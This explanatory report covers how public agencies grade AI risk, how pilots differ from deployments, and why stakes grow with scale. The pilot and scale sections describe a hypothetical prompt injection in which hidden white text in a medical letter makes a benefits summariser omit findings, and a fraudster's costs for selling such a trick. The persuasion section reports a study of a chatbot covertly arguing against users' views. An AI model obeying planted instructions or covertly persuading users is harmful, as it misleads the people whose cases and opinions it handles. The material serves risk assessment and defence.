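A central authority can settle an ambiguous classification for everyone, but it may choose the wrong level. In August 2026 the US government's personnel office, OPM, advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This should make agencies' classifications more consistent. But if OPM has underestimated how much recruiters rely on such tools, the agencies that follow its advice will all classify them too low.

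### Remedies

An independent reviewer removes the most obvious incentive to lower a grade, as long as the reviewer does not answer to the person whose launch date depends on it. None of the classification studies tested whether independent review makes grades more accurate. Independence also does not reduce ambiguity, and a lawyer working alone may misunderstand the system, as Hauer's legal scholar sometimes did. A small team with legal and technical knowledge is the better choice.

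Written reasons take little effort to produce, and they made the Brookings analysis of downgrades possible. But the federal documentation rule, which OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* repeats, already applied when agencies made their 110 rebuttals. A reason that only restates the legal test is of little use. An official who writes that a score is not a principal basis for rejecting applicants should also say what the principal basis is and how often staff depart from the score.

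Public registers let outsiders notice a changed grade, as FedScoop did, but only if earlier versions remain available and each use keeps the same identifier. Brookings had to match entries by name because some agencies did not supply identifiers. Registers also leave out some uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that 65 of the US tax agency's 126 active uses were too sensitive to publish or were exempt research. Published entries can be incomplete too. AI Analytics found that agencies had left blank about 71% of the safeguard fields for high-impact uses. A blank field does not prove that the safeguard is missing, but outsiders cannot use the register to check.

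The best-supported remedy for honest error is a second classifier who grades the file before seeing the first grade. In Hauer's study, raters graded independently and then, through discussion, agreed on about nine in ten of the systems they had initially disagreed on, though the agreed grades were not necessarily correct. If both classifiers work for the project, they also share its incentives.

A language model can serve as an inexpensive extra classifier, but its errors depend on the set-up. The models in the start-up study mostly erred by classifying too high. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), a model's classifications matched those of human experts on 90% of 138 uses. The model classified the other 14 as low-risk, while the experts thought they had too little information to decide. Canada's practice of giving unknown answers the lowest score makes the same mistake. An organisation can use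 a model to pick out files for human attention, as long as the model can answer "not enough information" and a person reviews every file that gets that answer.

Spot checks cover files that nobody would otherwise open. The New York audit suggests that they can find many problems, but that the quality of the check matters, since two sets of officials reviewed the same companies and got very different results. A sample doesn't have to be large. If 20 of an organisation's 400 low-graded files have the wrong grade, a random sample of 30 has about an 80% chance of including at least one of them. Checkers should add every recent downgrade to the random sample.

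Outside inspectors can also catch an organisation that reports nothing. The US Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory. GAO found that the agency had published its first inventory only in March 2026 and could not explain the earlier gap, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. In September the agency's inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

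### Warning signs in a classification file

Any of these is a reason to look more closely, though none proves that the grade is wrong:

- The file describes the system as "supporting" staff but does not say how often they reject its output.
- The stated purpose is narrower than the one in the sales materials or staff instructions.
- Someone lowered the grade shortly before a duty took effect, and nothing about the use changed.
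- The reason for an exemption repeats the legal wording and contains no facts about this system.
- Unknown answers all count towards the lower grade.
- The person who approved the grade is also responsible for the launch date or the budget.
- Parts of the file contradict each other. One Energy Department entry, for a search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, is marked as not high-impact but records a waiver from a safeguard that only high-impact uses need.

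## Demonstrations, pilots and deployed systems

A grade that is right for a demonstration may be too low for a pilot of the same system, because even if the model is unchanged, its outputs begin to affect real people and busy staff take over from the researchers. Anyone who checks a classification file therefore needs to know which stage it describes.

### What changes between the stages

| | Demonstration | Pilot | Full deployment |
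|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the outputs | Not meant to decide anything | Affect some real people | Affect everyone the programme serves |
| Users | Researchers or curious visitors | A few volunteers or selected offices | All staff, including reluctant ones |
| Supervision | Varies from constant to none | The project team checks often | Staff check a sample |
| Duration | Minutes to weeks | Weeks or months | Years |
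| Opting out | Close the page | Usually possible, because the old process still runs | Often difficult |
| Reason to attack it | Amusement or publicity | Little, if few people know about it | Money or another advantage |

A pilot usually has lower stakes than a full deployment because it reaches fewer people and staff can correct errors sooner. The gravity of an error is the same, however. A sickness-benefit claimant who loses her income because of a faulty summary is harmed just as much if only two officers were using the summariser.

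Close supervision can make a pilot look safer than the deployment that follows. Two officers who volunteered to try the summariser may read every medical report alongside the summary, partly out of curiosity. When forty offices use it, officers with a backlog may read only the summary. The pilot would then have tested the tool with more careful readers than the deployment has. Including an ordinary office with its usual caseload in the pilot would give a more realistic result.

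Attacks are also rare in pilots. A dishonest claimant has little reason to study a tool that only two officers use. Once every office has it, he might hide an instruction in white text in a medical letter, telling the summariser to leave out an unfavourable finding. A pilot in which nobody tried this gives no evidence that the tool would resist it, so the project team has to try such attacks itself.

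A pilot that runs from January to March will also miss the summer's claims and next year's change in the benefit rules. A claimant who objects during the pilot can have another officer handle her case in the old way, but this may be impossible once the authority has reassigned those officers.

### Delphi, a demonstration that looked like an adviser

The public may use a demonstration's outputs for purposes its makers did not intend. One example is Delphi, a system that predicts people's moral judgements. The Allen Institute for AI released it on 14 October 2021 as a paper and a public website, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). Visitors typed in a situation and received a verdict such as "it's rude".

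The system had learned from 1.7 million judgements by crowdworkers. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system predicted the correct judgement for 92.8% of unseen examples from the same collection. The website drew more than four million queries, which the researchers called unexpectedly many for a research demonstration.

Social media users soon posted Delphi's mistakes. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Within days, the researchers added a disclaimer that "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans." They later made visitors tick three boxes before using the site.

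The number of queries doesn't show how many people took the answers seriously, and many visitors were clearly testing or mocking the system. But its design encouraged people to ask for advice. The researchers had trained it on questions such as "Should I yell at my co-worker?", and it answered with a verdict. A visitor who asked such a question seriously would have received something that looked like advice, regardless of the wording in the boxes.

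*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that models that make moral judgements, such as Delphi, are "unsafe at any accuracy". A moral judgement tells people how they ought to act, so a system that produces one is prescribing behaviour even if its makers only wanted to describe opinion. The system also presents an average opinion as the right answer, and nobody can argue with it or hold it to account.

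The Delphi researchers replied that they were describing particular people's judgements without endorsing them, and that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but Talat's point matters more for grading the website, because visitors see a verdict and not the survey behind it.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions. They had trained an improved version using queries that Delphi got wrong on the public site. On a test of whether it respected the same human rights for different groups, the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also published the code and models, so other people can now build products on them without a disclaimer.

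An assessor should grade a public demonstration as a pilot if visitors could plausibly act on its answers. A demonstration for twenty colleagues in a meeting room rarely needs that grade.

### Where the rules draw the line

Canada's directive exempts research but covers systems that affect real clients, even in a pilot. The exemption is meant to avoid overburdening researchers or discouraging them from exploring the technology. Departments must plan for compliance before a system reaches real clients, and should test their safeguards as well as the software.

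The United States is more lenient. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, exempts pilots from the minimum practices for high-impact AI on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- Where possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
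- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The memorandum gives no figure for "limited", so a pilot with 50,000 claimants over eighteen months might qualify. Under the third condition, the agency might not have to offer a choice to a claimant whose file an officer puts through a summariser, because she does not interact with the AI herself. The minimum practices include a human review and a chance to appeal, which people in a pilot may need most because the system is new.

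Research gets a separate exemption, but it does not cover research meant to develop a particular application for an agency's own use.

The European Union's AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. The second does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 sets the conditions for such tests, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act:

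- **Approval:** the provider submits a testing plan to the national authority. In most cases silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law rules that out.
- **Time:** the test may last six months. The provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.
- **Consent:** people must give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can have their data deleted.
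- **Reversal:** it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs effectively.
- **Incidents:** the provider must report serious incidents, and must suspend or end the test if it cannot reduce the danger immediately. It is liable under existing law for damage the test causes.

Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

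The July 2026 amendments extended Article 60 from the uses in Annex III to regulated products such as medical devices, as the old and new wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* shows. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the change has applied since 2 August 2026. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. Those tests do not have to meet the condition on reversal, presumably because some failures, such as a car not braking, cannot be reversed.

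Some common kinds of testing do not fit these categories. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised on, names three. Companies show an updated model to randomly chosen users of an existing service, give selected customers a private preview, or put an unreleased model on a public site where visitors compare models. Article 60 does not provide for testing general-purpose models or systems that are not high-risk. CERRE warns that providers could face heavy compliance costs if regulators treat all such tests as real-world testing or as a market launch, but that a very loose reading would weaken the Act. A provider that classifies its system as not high-risk also avoids Article 60, so a wrong classification removes protection from both the trial and the finished product.

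Suppose the health authority built its summariser itself and wants two officers to try it on live claims for three months. In Canada, the directive would apply in full but would impose few duties if the impact level were low. A US agency could skip most of the minimum practices once its chief AI officer had certified the pilot. In Europe, if the officers did not have to read the full reports, the authority would probably need an approved plan and each claimant's consent under Article 60. If it had bought a finished product instead, Article 60 would not apply, because the product would already be on the market and the pilot would count as ordinary use.

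The European conditions best protect the people in a test, who can refuse, withdraw and have an outcome reversed. The Canadian line covers more pilots because it also applies to purchased products and simple rule-based tools. The American exemption protects people least because its main safeguards apply only "where practicable" or "when possible".

None of these texts estimates how much its rule hinders innovation, but the ways it could do so are fairly clear. The European procedure can delay a test by a month, and asking for consent can distort the results if people with complicated medical histories refuse more often. The condition on reversal rules out this kind of test for some useful systems. Canadian departments have to complete a long questionnaire before a trial that may involve only a dozen clients, so they may be tempted to stay with sample data. American agencies can start quickly,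 but the people in the pilot bear more of the harm from mistakes.

The best arrangement would probably combine the Canadian starting point with the European rights to refuse and to have an outcome reversed. Both depend on whether a real person could be harmed, which is easier to establish than whether a pilot is "limited". The form for a small pilot could still be shorter.

### What a trial can prove

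Suppose reviewers check 300 claims from a pilot and find no serious failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have happened yet. If each case independently has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

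| Cases without a failure | Approximate bound (3/n) | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A trial of 300 cases with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, which would be serious in a programme with a million claims. A system that fails in one case out of 1,000 would get through 74% of such trials without a failure. If the reviewers had found one failure among the 300 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.6%.

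The bound for a small group can be far higher than the overall one. Suppose only six of the 300 claimants needed an interpreter. Even if all six cases were clean, the failure rate for this group could be as high as 39%, so the trial provides almost no evidence that the summariser works for them. Lowering their bound to 5% would take 59 clean cases. If they make up 2% of claimants, an ordinary sample would need about 2,950 claims to include that many. Selecting their claims deliberately and reporting the results separately would require far fewer.

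The calculation also relies on assumptions that pilots often break:

- **The cases are independent.** If 200 of the 300 claims include letters in the same hospital's format, one formatting problem could affect them all, and the trial contains much less evidence than its size suggests.
- **Reviewers notice every failure.** If they would catch only half, 300 apparently clean cases leave a rate of up to 2%. To find an omission, someone has to read the full file, which takes time the summariser was supposed to save.
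- **The cases resemble later ones.** A volunteer office may have simpler claims, and an attacker will deliberately choose cases that make the system fail.
- **The system stays the same.** Results for one version may not hold after the supplier replaces the model.

### Three tests in real settings

Even a large test can miss problems if it takes place in the wrong setting. Google had developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, with accuracy close to that of specialists. Beede and colleagues (2020) observed its use in eleven Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of the 1,838 images nurses submitted (21%) as too poor to grade.

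Many clinics could not properly darken a room for the photographs, and slow internet connections delayed the results. When the system rejected an image, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. These problems would not have lowered the model's accuracy score on stored images, because rejecting a photograph does not count as a wrong diagnosis.

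The project recovered from these problems. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists. In 2024 Google announced partnerships to provide six million screenings in Thailand and India over ten years. The early observations were useful because researchers made them while the system was still in a few clinics.

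Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was widely used before it was independently tested. Epic is a large American supplier of hospital software, and hundreds of hospitals had the model. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

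At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. It would have raised alerts for 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis. Overall, it scored 0.63 at distinguishing stays with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

A hospital could have found this out without putting any patient at risk by running a silent trial, in which the model runs on live records but staff don't see its scores. At Michigan's rates, about 450 hospital stays would include some 30 cases of sepsis, and the model would miss about 20 of them. A trial of that size would reveal a failure this common, though it couldn't rule out rare ones.

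Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before use. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the earlier version performed at about the level of chance on predictions made before doctors had started to act on a suspected infection. Part of its apparent predictive ability had come from data that reflected what the doctors were already doing.

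A pilot led Amsterdam to stop Smart Check, a system meant to select welfare applications for further investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the project, which the city tried hard to make fair. The model learned from the cases of 3,400 earlier welfare recipients and used 15 characteristics, which did not include gender or nationality. An early version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data.

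In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on live applications for three months. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was little better at choosing whom to flag. The bias had also reversed, with Dutch nationals and women now more likely to be wrongly flagged. A short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in each group, so chance may explain part of this reversal, but the city had no evidence that the problem was solved. The city ended the project that November and kept its manual process.

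Critics can fairly object that the city tested an uncertain system on people who depended on welfare, and a council representing benefit recipients had opposed the project. Running a silent trial first might have shown that the model flagged too many applicants, but the city would still have had to investigate some of them to learn whether the model was right. However, the pilot gave the city the information it needed, and the city acted on it.

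### Pilots that never end

Many pilots have no such ending, because they continue unless someone decides to stop them. Suppose the health authority's three months run out while the project manager is on leave. The two officers keep using the summariser because they like it, and a neighbouring office asks for access. The supplier's licence renews automatically. When an officer retires, the authority leaves the post empty because the summaries save time. A year later, it can't switch the tool off without creating a backlog, yet nobody has approved it for permanent use. The tool still gets the lighter checks meant for pilots because it is still recorded as one.

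Canada's Employment Insurance model also stayed in use after its original one-off task, but in that case the department completed a new assessment. The European rules make it harder to test a system indefinitely by limiting tests to twelve months, though the provider can start the second six months without a new approval. The American memorandum sets no time limit.

An end date works best if the system's access to live cases stops automatically on that day unless a named official signs a review. Forgetting about the pilot then ends it. The success criteria need to be in writing before the first live case, because by the end someone will usually be able to find a measure on which the pilot did well. For the summariser, the authority might write:

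- Officers will use it on 600 claims, including at least 59 from people who need an interpreter.
- A second officer will read every full file. A serious omission pauses the pilot until the team has explained it.
- Officers must decide claims at least 10% faster than a similar office that doesn't use the tool, with no increase in successful appeals.
- Access ends on 30 June. The head of benefits may extend it once, by three months, after a new review.

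The criteria also have to suit the size of the pilot. If the authority wants confidence that serious omissions affect fewer than 1% of claims, a pilot of 100 claims is too small. Even if it finds no serious omissions, the upper bound on their rate is about 3%. With 600 claims and no serious omissions, the upper bound is 0.5%.

Meeting the criteria would justify considering a larger deployment, but the authority would have to decide separately how much larger. Until it does, it should keep enough officers to process claims without the summariser. Otherwise it could not end the pilot even if the results were bad.

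## Why the same system carries higher stakes at larger scale

Suppose the health authority extends its summariser from two officers to forty offices after a successful pilot. The stakes rise because each fault can reach more people, even though the model hasn't changed and a single error is usually no more serious than before. Some of the conditions that limited harm in the pilot, such as close checking and a working alternative, also start to disappear.

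### Rare failures become almost certain

If a system handles N cases and each has a probability p of failing, then:

expected number of failures = N × p

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases, this gives:

| Cases | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
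| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 3,000,000 | 30 | Over 99.9% |

A pilot of 300 claims would almost certainly miss this failure. The second formula applies only if failures are independent. If they come in clusters, the expected number stays the same, but the authority may see nothing wrong for months and then fifty failures in a week.

ChatGPT has so many users that even tiny percentages are large numbers of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, Dataconomy (2025) puts the first group at over a million people a week, and City AM's *ChatGPT* puts the second at roughly 560,000. Yet a one-week test with 300 typical users would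 have a 64% chance of missing the first group entirely and an 81% chance of missing the second.

These figures count people who may be in danger, not failures by ChatGPT. To estimate failures, we also need to know how often it answers them badly. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot for rare events. The user base has since grown to more than a billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's August 2026 data. At the 2025 percentages, a billion weekly users would include about 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

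### The worst case gets worse

More use also brings more unusual inputs, and the most dangerous of a million inputs is likely to be worse than the most dangerous of a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate how much worse. An ordinary safety test runs each query once and records a pass or a fail. They instead measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model produces the harmful output when someone enters that query. The method has four steps:

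1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a small test set.
2. Take the ten highest values.
3. Convert each value to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to log n, where one query in n is at least that dangerous.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

A straight line here means each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same fraction. Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the harmful output one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst query in 10,000 would produce the harmful output about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60.

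Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their broader test of forecasts for the single worst query, 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts in that test were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

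With a tenfold margin of error, a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean an actual rate of one in 100. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning that a problem is coming, but not as evidence that a system is safe. The experiments also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, whereas real users change and attackers adapt. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 900 queries to a billion is more than a millionfold increase.

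The health authority could still use the basic idea by running each of its hardest files a hundred times. If the summariser leaves out the specialist's letter in 5% of runs on a particular file, testing that file once would miss the problem 95% of the time.

### Errors stop being independent

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable candidate 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all use the same system with the same criteria, one mistake leads all ten to reject her, and the chance of that is one in ten.

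If 1,000 suitable candidates apply to all ten employers, there would be about 1,000 wrong rejections in total whether the employers used independent systems or a shared one. Independent systems would spread these over some 650 people, virtually all of whom could still turn to other employers. The shared system would concentrate them on 100 people, and the harm to each would be graver because they would lose access to all ten jobs and couldn't make up for it by applying elsewhere.

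The risk that every employer rejects an applicant rises faster than the number of employers that share the system, because each employer that switches to it removes one independent decision and makes that outcome ten times as likely.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of this effect:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

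A value of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example above, the value is a billion. In the paper's experiments on credit and census data, models that shared training data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate data, although the two groups' error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to specific tasks, had mixed effects. In the image tests, failures overlapped most among the models built without a foundation model.

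*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from real hiring, using 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) received no recommendation from pymetrics. At the average rejection rate of 42%, ten independent decisions would have rejected only about 0.02% of applicants from all ten positions, though these people may have chosen unusually selective positions. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent. The researchers did not know which applicants were suitable, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes.

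Models from different vendors may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. The paper also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent.

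Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models from ten companies on simulated hiring decisions. The models unanimously rejected 5.6% of applicants before the further training that prepares models for practical use, and 17.3% after it. After training, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because the training made the models less likely to choose older applicants.

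A shared system can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that could each use their own ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. If both use the shared ranking and the first firm hires the top candidate, the second has to take the next candidate on the same list, even if a mistake put that person there. With its own ranking, the second firm would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that each firm can be better off using the shared ranking whatever the other does, although the two would hire better people overall if both used their own.

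Some researchers think these dangers are overstated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in its model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that sharing a system raises the risk of exclusion everywhere, but accepts that several equally good algorithms provide more information than one. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that applicants may even gain on average, because firms still fill about the same number of posts and the most popular candidates can choose between offers. But an average gain is little help to someone whom every employer has rejected, so an assessor should record how many organisations use the same system.

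When customers share a system, its failures also affect them at the same time. A faulty update can reach every customer within days, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update did in April 2025.

### New people arrive

A system's overall failure rate depends on who uses it, so it can rise even if the system performs exactly as before for each group. Suppose the summariser fails on 5% of claims that need an interpreter and on 0.5% of all others. In the pilot, 2% of claims need an interpreter, so the overall rate is:

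(0.02 × 5%) + (0.98 × 0.5%) = 0.59%

Several of the forty offices are in large cities, where 20% of claims need an interpreter. If that share becomes the average, the failure rate rises to 1.4%. A pilot of 600 claims at the original, lower rate would have about 3.5 failures, while 60,000 claims at 1.4% would have 840. A hundredfold increase in claims would therefore produce about 240 times as many failures.

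OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users have become more global and diverse, and that they use it for a broader range of tasks. IT之家 reports that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over rose by five percentage points in a year. Practical advice is now the largest category of requests, at 28.1%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. A 2024 safety test that concentrated on writing tasks would cover much less of what people ask today.

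### Human checking falls behind

Suppose a checker needs 15 minutes to compare a summary with the full file and has six hours a day for this work. That allows 24 files a day.

| | 40 cases a day | 4,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers needed to read every file | 2 | 167 |
| Share that two checkers can read | 100% | 1.2% |
| Time per file if two checkers must cover everything | 18 minutes | 11 seconds |

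If one summary in 1,000 has a serious omission, an authority with 40 cases a day would have one about every 25 working days, and a checker would have a good chance of catching it before it did harm. An authority with 4,000 cases a day would have four every day. Two checkers reading a random sample would find one about every 21 working days, and by then about 80 others would have gone through undetected.

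The authority could use software to pick out suspicious files. If it flags 90% of bad summaries and 1% of good ones, it would flag about 44 files a day, which two checkers could handle. But only about four would have a real omission, and checkers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading carefully. The software would also miss kinds of failure its designers had not thought of.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* gives a real example of this strain, describing a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. In the pymetrics data, each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications. Even at five minutes each, one recruiter would need about 200 hours to read them.

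### Attackers gain a reason to try

An attack carried out for profit becomes worthwhile when the expected income exceeds the cost of developing it. Suppose it costs a fraudster €10,000 to find a hidden instruction that makes the summariser leave out unfavourable findings. He can sell the trick for €50, and one claimant in a hundred would buy it. He would then earn an average of 50 cents per claim in the system, so he would break even at 20,000 claims. A pilot with 600 claims would bring him €300, but 200,000 claims would bring him €100,000. If better tools cut his costs to €1,000, he would break even at 2,000 claims.

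Once a fraudster finds a trick that gets past the system in one office, it works in every office that uses the same system. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer security researchers have long compared this to planting the same crop in every field, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest. If the offices used different systems, the fraudster would have to develop several tricks.

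Some attackers want attention rather than money. Within days of Delphi's release, people tried to make it give embarrassing answers, so a small public demonstration may attract attacks that a larger internal tool does not. An assessor should therefore estimate how much money or attention each likely attacker could gain.

### Dependence makes switching off harmful

Going back to the old process gets harder once an organisation has reorganised around the system. Suppose an officer can decide 16 claims a day alone and 20 with the summariser. To handle 4,000 claims a day, the authority needs 250 officers without it and 200 with it. If the authority keeps only 200 and the summariser fails, they can decide 3,200 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 800 a day and 24,000 more people are waiting after 30 working days.

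If the summariser then proves faulty, managers must either keep using it or leave thousands of people without a decision on their income. In a pilot, two officers working without it would fall behind by only eight claims a day, which their colleagues could take on.

If many organisations depend on the same supplier, they all lose its service at once if that supplier fails. By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from HireVue, a hiring-software company. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a long outage at HireVue could delay or disrupt hiring at thousands of employers.

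Individuals can become dependent too. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some of them might be distressed if the company withdrew the model or changed how it behaves.

### Small shifts of opinion

A chatbot that raises support for a proposal by one percentage point changes 1,000 votes among 100,000 voters, but 100,000 votes among ten million.

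*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 American voters that tested how far a chatbot can shift opinion. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

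Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and open persuasion by 21. The effect of covert persuasion did not clearly grow from week to week. One reason it was so small is that 40% of the participants assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform.

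In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters in direct conversation. But participants in such studies have agreed to the conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence yet of this persuasive power outside studies, which fits Velez's results.

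The stakes could still be high for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, despite the low estimate for covert persuasion. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the vote ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among ten million voters, that ranges from 160,000 votes in the opposite direction to 370,000 in the intended one. The experiment was too small to detect a shift of half a point, which would be 50,000 votes.

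The stakes also depend on the number of competing chatbots. If ten equally popular chatbots each shifted their own users' opinions by one point in a random direction, the shifts would partly cancel, leaving a typical net shift of about 0.3 points across all users, while a single dominant chatbot would produce the full point.

### What improves with scale

Greater use also helps developers find rare faults. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases would take an average of 2,500 working days, or about ten years, to appear at 40 cases a day, but only 25 working days at 4,000 cases a day. Developers can then correct the fault for every user at once, whereas an authority with 200 officers would have to retrain each of them.

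OpenAI used data from real conversations and advice from more than 170 clinicians to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. Clinicians who compared the new model with an older one found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses in difficult conversations. These are the company's own figures, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that a safeguard for teenagers had not worked.

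More data can also hide a problem if nobody breaks it down. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That gap passed the usual American test, which flags any group selected at less than 80% of the highest group's rate. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants.

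Scale also makes safeguards cheaper per person. An audit that costs €200,000 comes to €333 per claim in a pilot of 600 claims, but 20 cents per claim if there are a million. At that scale, it is hard for an organisation to justify refusing the audit because of its cost.

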